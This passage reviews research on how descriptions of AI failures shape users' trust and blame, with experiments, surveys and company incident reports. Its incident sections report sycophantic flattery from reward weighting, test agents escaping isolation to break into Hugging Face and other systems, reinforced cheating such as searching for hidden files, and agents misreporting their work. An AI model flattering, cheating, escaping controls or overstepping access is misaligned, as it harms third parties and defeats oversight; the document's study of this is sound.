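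It is unclear whether Drew deserved the higher ratings, because the researchers planned both the mistake and the correction. With a real chatbot, the value of self-correction depends on how many of its mistakes it catches. Suppose it gets 10 answers in 100 wrong. If it later corrects six of them, four of the 94 answers it leaves alone are wrong, or about 4%. If it corrects only one, nine of the remaining 99 are wrong, or about 9%. Users who see a single correction don't know which chatbot they have, and could easily assume an answer is right because the chatbot hasn't retracted it.

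One participant said that Drew seemed more honest because it was willing to check its statements. Sen and Lee asked about trust and beliefs but didn't study how people used Drew's later advice. A follow-up could have Drew make a second false claim and leave it uncorrected. If people in the self-correction group accepted the second claim more often than the others, the extra credibility would have led them to rely on Drew when they shouldn't.

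Tabatabaei and colleagues studied a robot that sometimes noticed its mistakes without being able to fix them. Each of 54 people solved six tangram puzzles with a one-armed robot, fitting flat pieces into an outline. In three of the puzzles, the robot made a mistake. It froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or failed to grip a piece and carried on as if holding it.

Each participant saw three reactions from the robot. In one, it showed no awareness of the failure. In another, it said that something might have gone wrong, apologised and asked the participant to make any necessary fixes. In the third, it named the mistake and apologised, and if it had misplaced or failed to grip a piece, it also corrected the problem.

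Trust averaged 6.66 out of 7 before any failure and 5.69 after the first. When the robot had misplaced a piece or failed to grip one, people trusted it significantly more if it showed awareness of the failure, through either a vague admission or an exact diagnosis with a repair. The two responses did about equally well, although a study of this size could easily miss a modest difference. When the robot froze, its reaction made no significant difference to trust.

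Higher trust after the vague admission was partly warranted. The robot was no better at placing pieces, but people could worry less about missing a mistake if it told them when to look. A robot that also repairs the mistake saves them more work, but the trust ratings did not clearly reflect this. The researchers had told participants beforehand that the robot could detect some of its mistakes, so its silence after a mistake may have looked worse than it otherwise would have. They measured trust and perceived intelligence, but not whether people checked the robot's work when they needed to.

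The experiment also compared repeated failures of one kind with failures of different kinds. The first pattern resembles a defect and the second resembles general immaturity, although people experienced the pattern instead of reading a description of it. After the second failure, they rated the robot as less intelligent if it had failed in two different ways than if it had failed twice in the same way. This difference disappeared by the third failure, and the difference in trust was never statistically significant. If descriptions have the same effect, a company that calls one recurring fault "still learning" could make its system seem less capable than if it had named the fault.

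## Experiments on who is blamed when a failure looks accidental or intended

A company that calls its system "still learning" after a failure may want less blame as well as more trust. If the phrase works, people might blame everyone less, or they might shift blame from the company to the AI or the user. The difference matters to the man who took the wrong painkiller dose, because as the user he could be blamed more.

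How researchers ask about blame determines whether they can tell these outcomes apart. The table shows made-up ratings in which people score each party's blame separately, from 0 to 100.

| | Company | AI | User | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80 | 40 | 30 | 150 |
| "Still learning", if blame falls | 60 | 40 | 30 | 130 |
| "Still learning", if blame moves | 60 | 50 | 40 | 150 |

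If people instead had to divide 100 points among the three parties, the company's share in the second row would fall from 53 to 46. The AI's and the user's shares would rise, even though people blamed them no more than before. Only separate ratings can show that blame has fallen overall.

### "Made an error" or "was designed"

A report of a failure can present the AI as an agent that did something or as a product that a company built. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, tested whether this framing changes who people hold responsible. In their story, a chatbot called Dr. A.I. recommended a dangerous home cure for a cold. Several people went to hospital and one died.

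Of the 122 students in the final sample, 57 read that Dr. A.I. "tried to provide accurate, tailored medical advice" and "made an error". The other 65 read that a company had created Dr. A.I., that it "was designed to" give such advice, and that it had generated the recommendation. Everyone then rated how responsible the company, the AI and the patients were, from 1 to 100. The averages were:

| Responsibility of | Agent wording | Product wording |
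|---|---|---|
| The company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| The AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| The patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

The agent wording is close to accident framing because it describes good intentions and a slip. The product wording is not quite design framing because it doesn't mention any company decision that led to the bad advice. The two versions differ in several ways, including the word "error" and the claim that the AI was trying to help, so the study can't show which difference mattered.

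On these averages, nothing happened. But many students chose 0, 50 or 100, which makes an average a poor summary, so Petersen and Almor used a cumulative link model. This kind of model uses only the order of the ratings and estimates the odds that a rating will be above any given level:

log-odds of a higher rating = baseline + b × wording + d × wording × log(experience) + c × log(experience)

Wording is 0 for one version of the story and 1 for the other, and experience is each student's rating of their own experience with AI. The effect of the wording is therefore b + d × log(experience), which can differ between novices and experienced users.

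Petersen and Almor conclude from this model that the agent wording led students to hold the company less responsible (p = 0.036), especially students with more AI experience. They also conclude that it led only students with less experience to hold the AI more responsible. If so, more experienced students blamed the company less without blaming the AI more, so the wording didn't simply move blame from one to the other.

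The reported effect is open to doubt because the company's average rating was slightly higher with the agent wording, the opposite of what was reported. The ratings also varied so much that the true difference in averages could plausibly be anything from 5 points lower to 11 points higher.

The other reason is that, for the company, b and d have opposite signs in the published results. The effect of the wording should therefore weaken or reverse as experience rises, but Petersen and Almor describe an effect that holds for everyone and grows with experience. The signs would fit if the agent wording raised the company's responsibility among the least experienced students and lowered it among the more experienced, which would also explain why the averages were so close.

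Experience with AI had a clearer effect than wording. The least experienced quarter of the students rated the AI's responsibility at 59.6 on average, and the most experienced quarter rated it at 33.8. Ratings of the company's responsibility had almost no correlation with experience, so overall blame in this study seems to have fallen as experience rose. However, most of the students rated their experience as low, and the study can't show how engineers would respond.

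### How much the AI decided for itself

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) varied both what the AI did and how the story described it. In their first study, 50 people read about a user who asked an AI to "generate money quickly". The AI hacked hundreds of bank accounts without being told to break the law. Blame averaged 78.4 out of 100 for the AI and 45 for the user.

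Later studies, with new participants, changed how much the AI decided for itself and added a developer. The average blame ratings, rounded to whole numbers, were:

| Story | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user orders the hack | 87 | 47 | Not mentioned |
| The user asks for money and the AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 | Not mentioned |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the method | 49 | 73 | Not mentioned |
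| The user orders the hack, and the developer had ignored test results | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| The user asks for money, and the developer had skipped tests | 36 | 68 | 82 |

When the AI chose the method, blame moved from the user to the AI. Letting it choose the goal as well made no further difference. In the story where the AI chose both, the user had only told it that he wanted money for a political campaign, yet people still gave him about half the maximum blame, perhaps because some people blame a user just for being involved.

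The phrase "still learning" can suggest that a system picks up its behaviour by itself. People who take it that way may see the AI as more autonomous and, given these results, blame it more. Carro and Lagnado didn't test this, since their stories describe what the AI did, not how it learned to do it.

Adding a careless developer to the second story reduced the user's blame from 50 to 36 but had no significant effect on the AI's. Total blame rose from about 123 to 187, so the developer's share was mostly new blame, not blame shifted from the others. The fall in the user's blame was only just significant (p = 0.044), and it came from comparing studies with different participants and slightly different stories.

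People blamed the user less in the version with a developer, even though the user in that version went shopping and left the AI unsupervised, and the developer said that users were expected to watch it continuously. A company that has skipped its own safety tests may therefore gain little by pointing out what the user should have done.

The developer received about as much blame for a deliberate trade-off as for an oversight. In one story, the developer knew from tests that the AI could help attack banks but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, the developer hadn't tested it properly. Weiner's theory would suggest more anger at the trade-off, which matches design framing, than at the oversight. But blame averaged 78 for the trade-off and 82 for the inadequate testing, which was not a significant difference. The user in the trade-off story was a criminal, however, which may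 have drawn attention away from the developer.

People also seem to blame an AI less than a person for the same act. Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles so that an AI asked for money and a man chose to hack the bank. The man's blame averaged 94 for choosing to hack and 50 for asking, compared with 74 and 26 for the AI. Presenting an AI as the one that acted might therefore reduce blame overall, if people would otherwise have blamed a human for the same act.

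More technical detail can similarly reduce the blame placed on the user. In another version, the story divided the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. The user's average blame was 28, compared with 50 when the AI was a single system, while the model's was 70 and the tool's was 79. This study didn't mention a developer, so it can't show whether such detail would also make people blame the company less.

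### When nobody can blame the AI

An AI can't pay compensation or change its own safety policy, so if a company's wording leads people to blame the AI, someone else may later have to take on that blame. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied who would take it on.

Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors, each in two of four cases. In one case, an AI system deleted a business's data, and in another, it leaked an author's manuscript. The jurors divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that had deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI isn't a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

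About 36% of the jurors gave the AI some fault in at least one case. They did so in 37% to 40% of judgements on the two cases that Nguyen and colleagues wrote so that the company helped cause the harm, and in 10% to 16% of judgements on the other two. The cases differ in other ways too, but this suggests that people blame the AI more often when the company behind it also did something wrong.

Three jurors who began with the same division show what could happen next.

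| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One juror, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another juror, without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| A third juror, without the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

One juror transferred the AI's entire share of the fault to the company. Another divided it among the other parties in proportion to their existing shares. The third increased the victim's and user's combined share by more than the AI's original share, and reduced the company's.

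In 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI (73%), some of its fault went to the victim or the user. Much of this was proportional rescaling, as with the second juror, but in 26 of 95 judgements (27%) the victim or the user received more than their proportional share. Nguyen and colleagues had no comparison group that simply divided the fault twice, so some of these changes may only show that people don't give the same answer each time.

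Even proportional rescaling would benefit a company whose wording draws blame to its AI. Suppose that jurors would have given the company 60% of the fault, the user 30% and the victim 10%, but that the phrase "still learning" moves 20 points from the company to the AI. The company now has 40%. Once jurors learn that the AI can't be at fault, they divide its 20% in proportion, and the company's share becomes:

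40 / (40 + 30 + 10) = 50%

The company's share of the blame ends up 10 points lower than it would have been, while the user's rises to 37.5% and the victim's to 12.5%. No experiment has tested both steps together. The mock-jury study also can't show whether any phrase would make people blame everyone less, because the shares had to add up to 100%.

Whether people blame an AI seems to depend little on whether they think of it as a kind of person. Jurors who thought the AI systems they use were better at planning or had more feelings gave the AI in the cases only slightly more fault, if any. The correlations were 0.12 and 0.11, and both could be due to chance. A company can therefore expect some customers to blame its AI even if they know it's a machine.

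### Control and expectations

In *How do people react to AI failure?* (Jones-Jang and Park, 2023), 541 American adults read about a patient who died after brain surgery or a lawsuit that ended in defeat. The surgeon or jury was either human or an "AI Robot". Participants rated the human's decision as fairer than the AI's, at 2.72 compared with 2.28 out of 5.

Jones-Jang and Park used mediation analysis to examine two possible reasons for the gap. Participants thought the AI had less control over the outcome than a human would, which went with slightly more lenient ratings (by 0.03 points). They also thought the AI had performed less consistently, which went with harsher ratings (by 0.10). Both effects are in the expected direction, since attribution theory predicts leniency towards anyone who couldn't control what happened. But together they leave about 0.37 of the 0.44 points unexplained,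 and the effect of control was barely distinguishable from zero.

A second experiment, with 599 people, changed expectations directly. Some participants read that experts had given them a 97% chance of getting a job or winning a lawsuit, and others read that it was 50%. All of them then lost. Participants thought an AI's decision was less fair if they had expected to win, but their expectations made little difference when a human had decided.

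Jones-Jang and Park suggest that companies could reduce aversion to AI by lowering expectations or disclosing that AI can err. Describing an AI as "still learning" does both. But the 97% figure referred to the participant's chances, not the AI's accuracy, and a decision can seem unfair even when no one is to blame. The study also measured only how fair people found the decision, so those who excused the AI might have blamed its developer instead. Jones-Jang and Park cite earlier research in which people spread blame to programmers, organisations and users.

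Other researchers have applied attribution theory to trust after a failure. *Exploring the mechanism of sustained consumer trust in AI chatbots* (Gu, Zhang and Zeng, 2024) uses it to model how companies can keep consumers' trust when a chatbot fails to provide a service. *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* (Chen, Luo and Yin, 2025) reports an experiment with 512 people on failures by an AI doctor. Trust recovered more when the explanation gave an internal cause than when it gave an external one. A company that deflects blame may therefore recover less trust than one that accepts it, though the study was about trust repair and can't show whom participants blamed.

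### Accidental errors and conflicts of interest

An adviser may fail by accident or because its interests conflict with the user's. Kormylo's dissertation, *A Jagged Little Pill* (2023), reports an experiment that compared these two risks. 275 people played 40 rounds of an investment game for money. In each round, they could decide how much to invest or leave the decision to an adviser. Some had an adviser who was a business student they had met on a video call, and the others had an algorithm. Both gave the same advice, worked out by the same rule.

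After ten rounds, a third of the participants read that the adviser would occasionally make an accidental error. Another third read that its incentives didn't match theirs and that it would sometimes deliberately invest too much. The rest got no warning. Over the next 30 rounds, people used the adviser this often:

| Warning | Human adviser | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1% | 40.6% |
| Accidental error | 45.2% | 48.9% |
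| Conflict of interest | 29.1% | 46.2% |

The possibility of an accident didn't deter people from using either adviser. A conflict of interest cut use of the human adviser by 16 percentage points but didn't reduce use of the algorithm. Economists call reluctance to risk a breach of trust *betrayal aversion*. A smaller experiment with 123 students found a similar pattern, and the published version of the research, *Till Tech Do Us Part*, also concludes that people showed no betrayal aversion towards algorithms.

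The adviser's rule earned more than people's own choices, so those who avoided the human adviser relied on the advice too little. They earned about $2 less, compared with an average of around $10, although that difference could be due to chance. Ignoring the conflict of interest was the better policy in this game, but it would be a worse one with a real financial chatbot whose maker earned commission on the products it recommended, because the conflict could then cost users money.

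For design framing, this suggests that people may tolerate self-interest in software that they wouldn't tolerate in a person. But the algorithm in the game had no visible owner. If the warning named a company that had chosen to put its own profits first, users might react to the algorithm as participants did to the human adviser. Adding a third adviser, described as "an algorithm that Acme built to increase its commission", would test this. The experiment measured reliance and feelings of betrayal, but not whom participants would blame for a loss.

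People do respond to an AI's supposed motives in other settings. In 2023, Pataranutaporn and colleagues told users that the same chatbot was caring, neutral or manipulative, and those who expected it to be caring found it more trustworthy. This suggests that saying an AI "tried" to help, as in the story about Dr. A.I., could improve people's opinion of it. But the experiment concerned expectations before a conversation, not blame after a failure, so it offers no evidence that the maker would be blamed less.

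Explanations that mention intentions may also have a drawback. In *Intentional or Designed?*, Lv, Sun and colleagues (2024) recorded people's brain activity as they saw failures by a generative AI. Some explanations attributed the AI's behaviour to humanlike intentions, and others to its design. When the AI failed at an emotional task, the explanations that mentioned intentions produced stronger theta-band activity, which researchers associate with detecting conflict. These explanations may have clashed with what people expected of a machine, but we can't tell from brain activity whom they blamed.

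### Where "still learning" could move blame

None of these experiments described an AI as still learning, so the effect of immaturity framing on blame is unknown. The studies by Petersen and Almor, Carro and Lagnado, and Nguyen and colleagues measured the responsibility assigned to several parties, so they can show it shifting from one party to another. The experiments on fairness, trust and betrayal aversion only suggest how people might react.

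"Still learning" could plausibly direct blame to any of the parties. It could draw blame to the AI, in the way that Petersen and Almor describe, because it makes the AI the subject of a verb that people normally use for children and animals. One mock juror reasoned like this about the AI that deleted business data, giving it 65% of the fault for acting without checking and saying there was no need to blame the company separately.

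The phrase "still learning" could also lead people to blame the company, since they may hold it responsible for teaching the AI. Another juror gave the AI only 20% of the fault for leaking the manuscript because "it is up to the deployer to teach it that". People might also take the phrase as an admission that the company released an unfinished product. In Carro and Lagnado's stories, developers who had neglected safety received more blame than the AI. Describing a failure as immaturity could therefore backfire, particularly for a medical chatbot, which people expect a company to test before release.

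People may also blame the user. *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) reports that participants found fault with the human user in every scenario, most often for not understanding what the AI could and couldn't do. One said of a user who kept arguing with an AI, "You can always just walk away". Others blamed the programmer. When a company says its chatbot is "still learning", it is warning users, and people may judge a user who ignored that warning more harshly. The man who trusted the painkiller dose could lose sympathy for this reason, even if the warning didn't mention kidneys.

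An experiment could separate the idea of immaturity from the grammar of the phrase by giving people one of these statements about the painkiller dose:

| Framing | Who acts | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Immaturity | The AI | "The assistant is still learning about medicines." |
| Immaturity | The company | "We are still training the assistant on medicines." |
| Defect | The AI | "The assistant has a fault in how it handles medicines." |

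Participants would then rate how much they blamed the company, the assistant and the patient separately. If the company received less blame only when the statement described the assistant as learning, the grammar would explain the difference, not the idea of immaturity. If the company received less blame after both immaturity statements than after the defect statement, and neither the assistant nor the patient received more, total blame would have fallen.

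If ratings of the company varied as much as they did in Petersen and Almor's study, a study would need about 85 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference, and about 330 per group for a 5-point difference. Petersen and Almor had groups of 57 and 65, so a study of that size could easily miss a real effect of wording on whom people blame.

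## How developers have described real failures, and how users responded

In these experiments, the researchers wrote the statements themselves, and most were a sentence or two long. Real companies often write much more after a failure, giving a short description of what happened and a longer account of why, and the two don't always match.

| Failure | Company's description | Closest framing | Cause the company reported |
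|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI Overviews, May 2024 | "oddities and errors" | Accident | Few serious sources on some questions, satire, misread pages |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o, April 2025 | "the wrong call" | Design | Changes to training, and a decision to release despite testers' doubts |
| xAI's Grok, May 2025 | "an unauthorized modification" | Accident | Someone got round the company's review process |
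| xAI's Grok, July 2025 | "deprecated code" | Defect | Instructions that put engaging replies ahead of Grok's values |
| OpenAI's test agents, July 2026 | "warning shot" | None fits well | Training that reinforced cheating, tasks the agents couldn't solve, weak isolation |
| Anthropic's test agents, July 2026 | "misconfiguration" | Defect | A test environment that let the models reach the internet |

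### Google's odd answers

AI Overviews are summaries that Google's AI writes for its search results. Soon after Google offered them to everyone in the United States, people shared some strange ones, including a satirical answer to "How many rocks should I eat?" and a tip about using glue to keep cheese on pizza. Google wrote in its public explanation, *AI Overviews*, that with billions of searches a day "there are bound to be some oddities and errors".

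Google attributed the answer about rocks to a lack of serious sources rather than to chance. Hardly anyone had asked the question before, few serious pages discussed it, and a geological software company had republished a satirical article that did. Google had built the feature to show information backed by top web results, so it repeated the satire. Several of Google's repairs also changed when the system answers and which sources it uses. Google tried to stop overviews from appearing for nonsensical questions, limited satire, and relied less on forum posts where they could mislead. Design framing would therefore have suited these errors better than accident framing, though cases where the system misread a web page were closer to a defect.

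Google also reported finding content that broke its policies, such as harmful or obscene material, on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an overview. An answer can be wrong without breaking those policies, so this figure is not an error rate. Google's only statement about accuracy was that AI Overviews did about as well as featured snippets, an older search feature.

Even when errors are rare, saying so can mislead people who ask unusual questions. Suppose one search in 10,000 is on a subject with almost no serious sources, and the AI gets half of those wrong. These errors affect only one search in 20,000, but someone who asks such a question has a 50% chance of getting a wrong answer.

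### ChatGPT's flattery

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company withdrew the update within days. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", which was a choice, but it also suggested an accident by saying that good qualities in a chatbot can have "unintended side effects".

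OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, described the training choices behind the update in detail. Part of GPT-4o's training scored its answers on several measures and made high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For this update, OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main score's influence, which had been keeping flattery in check.

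A made-up example shows how this can happen. An honest answer scores 8 on the main measure and 5 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If users' ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest answer wins:

honest answer: 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.4

flattering answer: 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 9 = 6.6

If users' ratings count for 50% of the total, the flattering answer wins 7.5 to 6.5. It starts to win when they count for more than a third, so the behaviour depends on the weight the company chose.

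OpenAI also disclosed that some of its expert testers had felt the model was slightly off. None of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call," the company wrote. This is design framing, but it presents the decision as poor judgement, a failure of competence. A company can apparently admit to a choice without admitting to bad faith, although users may not see it that way.

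The software developer Simon Willison criticised the first explanation as "relatively thin". Willison (2025) wrote that he was "delighted" with the second and compared it to a good report on a service outage. One expert's opinion can't show how ordinary users reacted, but it is an example of someone responding better to a fuller admission than to a vague one.

### Grok's changing explanations

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated topics, such as a baseball player's salary. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI said that someone had changed Grok's system prompt, the written instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, and that the change broke the company's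 rules.

Coombs's theory of crisis communication treats a company as a victim when someone tampers with its product. But *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that xAI also admitted its review process "was circumvented", and a company is responsible for a review process that one person can get round. xAI promised to publish its system prompts, add checks on changes and set up a monitoring team, which are sensible repairs for a defect in its controls. Blaming tampering is also a weaker excuse under Coombs's theory because a co-founder had already blamed a rogue employee for an unapproved change in February, when Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

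In July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories. The chatbot later called one of these posts "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration", according to Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*. The account also posted that, thanks to X's millions of users, xAI could quickly "update the model where training could be improved". Both statements are close to immaturity framing, since the first attributes the error to a version Grok had outgrown and the second presents users as helping it learn.

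A few days later, xAI apologised and gave a different cause. Gold, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, reports that the company blamed an update that had been active for 16 hours, and said it had removed the "deprecated code", meaning code that developers intend to phase out. The problem lay in instructions written in plain English, though xAI's wording makes it sound like a defect. One instruction told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and another told it to keep its replies engaging. According to xAI, the instructions led Grok in some circumstances to ignore its core values to make a reply engaging.

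Someone wrote those instructions, so their content was a design choice even if they came back into use by mistake. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes another instruction, not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, which xAI removed on the day of the incident. xAI solved the problem by changing its instructions, whereas users who believed the explanation about an earlier version would have expected the solution to be a better model.

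Grok's own explanations deserve little weight. In May, its answer to CNBC was that nobody had programmed it to promote the idea of a white genocide, but xAI then said a modification had directed it to give "a specific response on a political topic".

### Agents that hacked real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could exploit software weaknesses. The models got past the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot" and evidence of what highly capable agents can do without proper safeguards.

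This description is almost the reverse of immaturity framing, because it attributes the failure to a system that became too capable for its safeguards. OpenAI expects other developers' models to become as capable soon. A reader who accepts this description should expect the danger to grow as models improve, whereas "still learning" would suggest that it will fade.

The causes that OpenAI reports are mostly matters of design. It had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test. In a training run that contributed to the main model involved, complex forms of cheating, such as searching for hidden files, had become more common, and the training then reinforced them. The agents also rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on a message board they had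 improvised.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) put the missed warnings in its headline. According to OpenAI, an internal team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July didn't know how significant this behavior was. In Coombs's terms, this kind of human error moves a crisis from the accidental group to the intentional one.

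Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) said that the models had reached the internet "due to a misconfiguration inside a third-party evaluation environment". This frames the failure as a defect in another organisation's product.

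The misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet, but not why they broke into other people's systems once there. Anthropic's post also mentions a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unauthorised actions. Fixing the test environment would therefore block one way onto the internet without changing the behaviour. Running both sets of tests without the models' cyber safeguards was also a deliberate choice, though it may be a reasonable way to measure what a model can do. Anthropic said it was still analysing the incidents.

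OpenAI said the breach had not affected its customers' data or its products. The breach gives someone who uses ChatGPT for recipes little reason to check them more carefully. The incidents matter more to people who let an agent work unsupervised on a computer that holds passwords or private files.

### Standing notices

Many AI products also carry a permanent notice that the system "can make mistakes" or is "experimental". The first wording gives no cause, and it is equally true of a chatbot that errs in 1% of its answers and one that errs in 30%. It wouldn't help a user decide whether to check an answer in the earlier example, where checking was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 6%. Calling a product "experimental" frames its failures as immaturity without giving a date by which it should have matured.

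Some users don't seem to take in notices that AI can make mistakes. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed people about their experience with ChatGPT, which already displayed a line saying that it could make mistakes. When asked how to reduce hallucinations, 16% of participants still recommended clear warnings about the uncertainty of such systems, and one wanted "a prominent indication that hallucinations may occur". At least two participants seem to have learned about hallucinations only from an example in the survey. One wrote that every answer they had ever received from AI now felt unsafe.

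That reaction suggests that a concrete example can lower users' trust when a general notice doesn't. But the example made the participant doubt every answer, including good ones, so they may have gone from trusting the AI too much to trusting it too little.

### How many users lose trust

Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people online in December 2024 and January 2025. They recruited participants, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, through their university, LinkedIn and email, and asked up to 15 questions, most of them open-ended. Of the 187 who had used a language model, 49% said that hallucinations had left their trust unchanged, 20% reported a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss.

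The 49% may include people who had never noticed a hallucination. Only 68% said that they had experienced one, while 18% said they hadn't and 14% weren't sure. If everyone in these last two groups reported unchanged trust, they account for 32 of the 49 percentage points. The share with unchanged trust among people who had experienced a hallucination could then be as low as:

(49 − 32) / 68 = 25%

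If nobody in those groups reported unchanged trust, the figure could be as high as 49 / 68 = 72%. The published percentages don't narrow this down. Trust that didn't change may also have been low already, since one participant had been "very skeptical from the beginning".

Ryser and colleagues conclude that trust was "not lost, but recalibrated", although half the participants reported losing some trust, and the survey didn't test whether the new level matched ChatGPT's accuracy any better than the old one. More encouragingly, about 38% said they always checked answers, 51% sometimes and 11% never. If they described themselves accurately, these users are unusually careful. In a global survey that Ryser and colleagues cite, 66% of employees relied on AI answers without checking them.

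One participant trusted ChatGPT "100%" when a mistake wouldn't matter, but only 70–80% when the answer had to be correct. An answer's accuracy doesn't depend on how much someone needs it to be correct, so the participant was describing how much they relied on ChatGPT.

### Users who carry on

Losing trust rarely led people to stop using ChatGPT. Only two of Ryser and colleagues' participants reported using it less as a supporting tool. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied why people keep using chatbots. Between April and July 2025, they followed 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore, nearly all of whom used chatbots daily. Participants recorded video diaries and gave interviews of about two hours at home or at work, and 12 gave a second interview.

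Rhonda, a business owner, asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the presentation was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, so she had to prepare it herself. She kept using the chatbot because she felt it had helped her with more important things, including leaving a religious cult. Beacock and colleagues found that many participants rejected errors as a reason to use AI less, because they felt AI made them more capable.

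Sal, a medical student, found that a chatbot had invented a key figure in some investment advice. He demanded to know how it would stop this from happening again, and it replied with a fire emoji. He laughed it off. "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place," he told the researchers. Sal had asked for the kind of promise tested in trust-repair experiments, and he kept using the chatbot without getting one. Describing the chatbot as "still learning" might make no difference to someone like him, because he already expects errors and finds it useful anyway.

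Beacock and colleagues argue that theories of trust may no longer explain how people use chatbots. However, Lee and See had already separated trust from reliance and allowed for other influences on behaviour, which accounts for much of what the study found. It is also unclear how much these users gained, as the researchers warn that some of the gains may be illusory. A person who feels more capable may still be relying on wrong answers. The participants were keen early adopters. Google, which sells a chatbot, paid for the study and employs four of its nine authors.

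Some participants blamed themselves when work with a chatbot went badly. Lila kept revising the same work emails with ChatGPT, then berated herself for wasting time. She believed that whatever it produced was better than what she could write. Earlier experiments measured how much observers blame a user, but Lila blamed herself, with no company statement encouraging her to do so.

### How users explain the failures

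In autumn 2025, Shoufan and Esmaeil (*AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, 2026) asked 63 final-year computer engineering students at a university in Abu Dhabi three open questions: what hallucinations they had seen, how they recognised them and why they happened. Of the 63 students, 52 offered an explanation of why hallucinations happen.

Most explanations were about how AI generates text, especially that it predicts likely words instead of checking facts. Other explanations included gaps or errors in the training data, unclear prompts, and mistakes in the code. Several students wrongly thought that the AI looks up answers in a database and makes something up when it finds nothing. Few mentioned immaturity. Of the 152 comments students made about their experiences, only about four mentioned that newer models hallucinate less.

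The most common explanation, "It only predicts words", doesn't fit any of the four framings well. It describes a lasting cause, like a design choice, but without attributing it to anyone's choice. According to Weiner's theory, people who believe this explanation should expect more errors without getting angry about them, which is how Sal reacted. They may also overlook what the developer could have done differently, such as training the system to flag uncertain answers.

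Shoufan and Esmaeil warn that when a chatbot apologizes and agrees with a student's correction, the student may think the chatbot has learned from it, even if it has only adopted the student's view. They didn't measure trust or how often students make this mistake.

### Experience with agents

People hand whole tasks to AI agents, so a failure can do them more harm than a wrong answer would. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for cases in which an agent had carried out a task in a way its user didn't expect. They found 4,367 posts describing such failures, which they sorted into 23 types. In July and August 2026, 73 experienced users each read about five of the types and rated, from 1 to 5, how serious each was and how willing they would be to delegate again.

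Participants who had experienced a type of failure rated it 0.60 points less serious than those who thought it plausible but hadn't experienced it, and their willingness to delegate again was 0.87 points higher. Mittal and colleagues compare this to a known pattern in risky choices, in which people give more weight to a risk when they have read about it than when they have learned of it through experience. If the same pattern applies here, the written scenarios used in many of the experiments on framing may exaggerate how much a failure puts people off.

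Participants often responded to failures by changing how they worked. One found that an agent had changed more code than it should have, so they discarded the changes and redid the work. From then on, they always inspected the agent's changes instead of trusting its summary. This is close to appropriate reliance, because the participant checked for the kind of error that had occurred. Users most often proposed giving clearer instructions, and they tended to propose manual checks when an agent had misreported what it did.

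Bypassing security controls made people least willing to delegate again, with an average rating of 2.14 for willingness and 4.24 for seriousness. Only 5 of the 17 people who rated this failure had experienced it. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their agents' break-ins while the survey was running or about to start, and the news could have made such failures seem more serious. Nobody asked participants whether they had read the companies' explanations.

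The study also suggests caution with surveys that rely on memory. Before seeing any scenarios, only 36 of the 73 participants could describe a specific failure of the kind the researchers meant. Of the 16 people who later rated excessive flattery and apology, 13 had experienced it, yet none of the 73 had mentioned it unprompted. The surveys by Ryser and by Shoufan probably missed many failures for the same reason.

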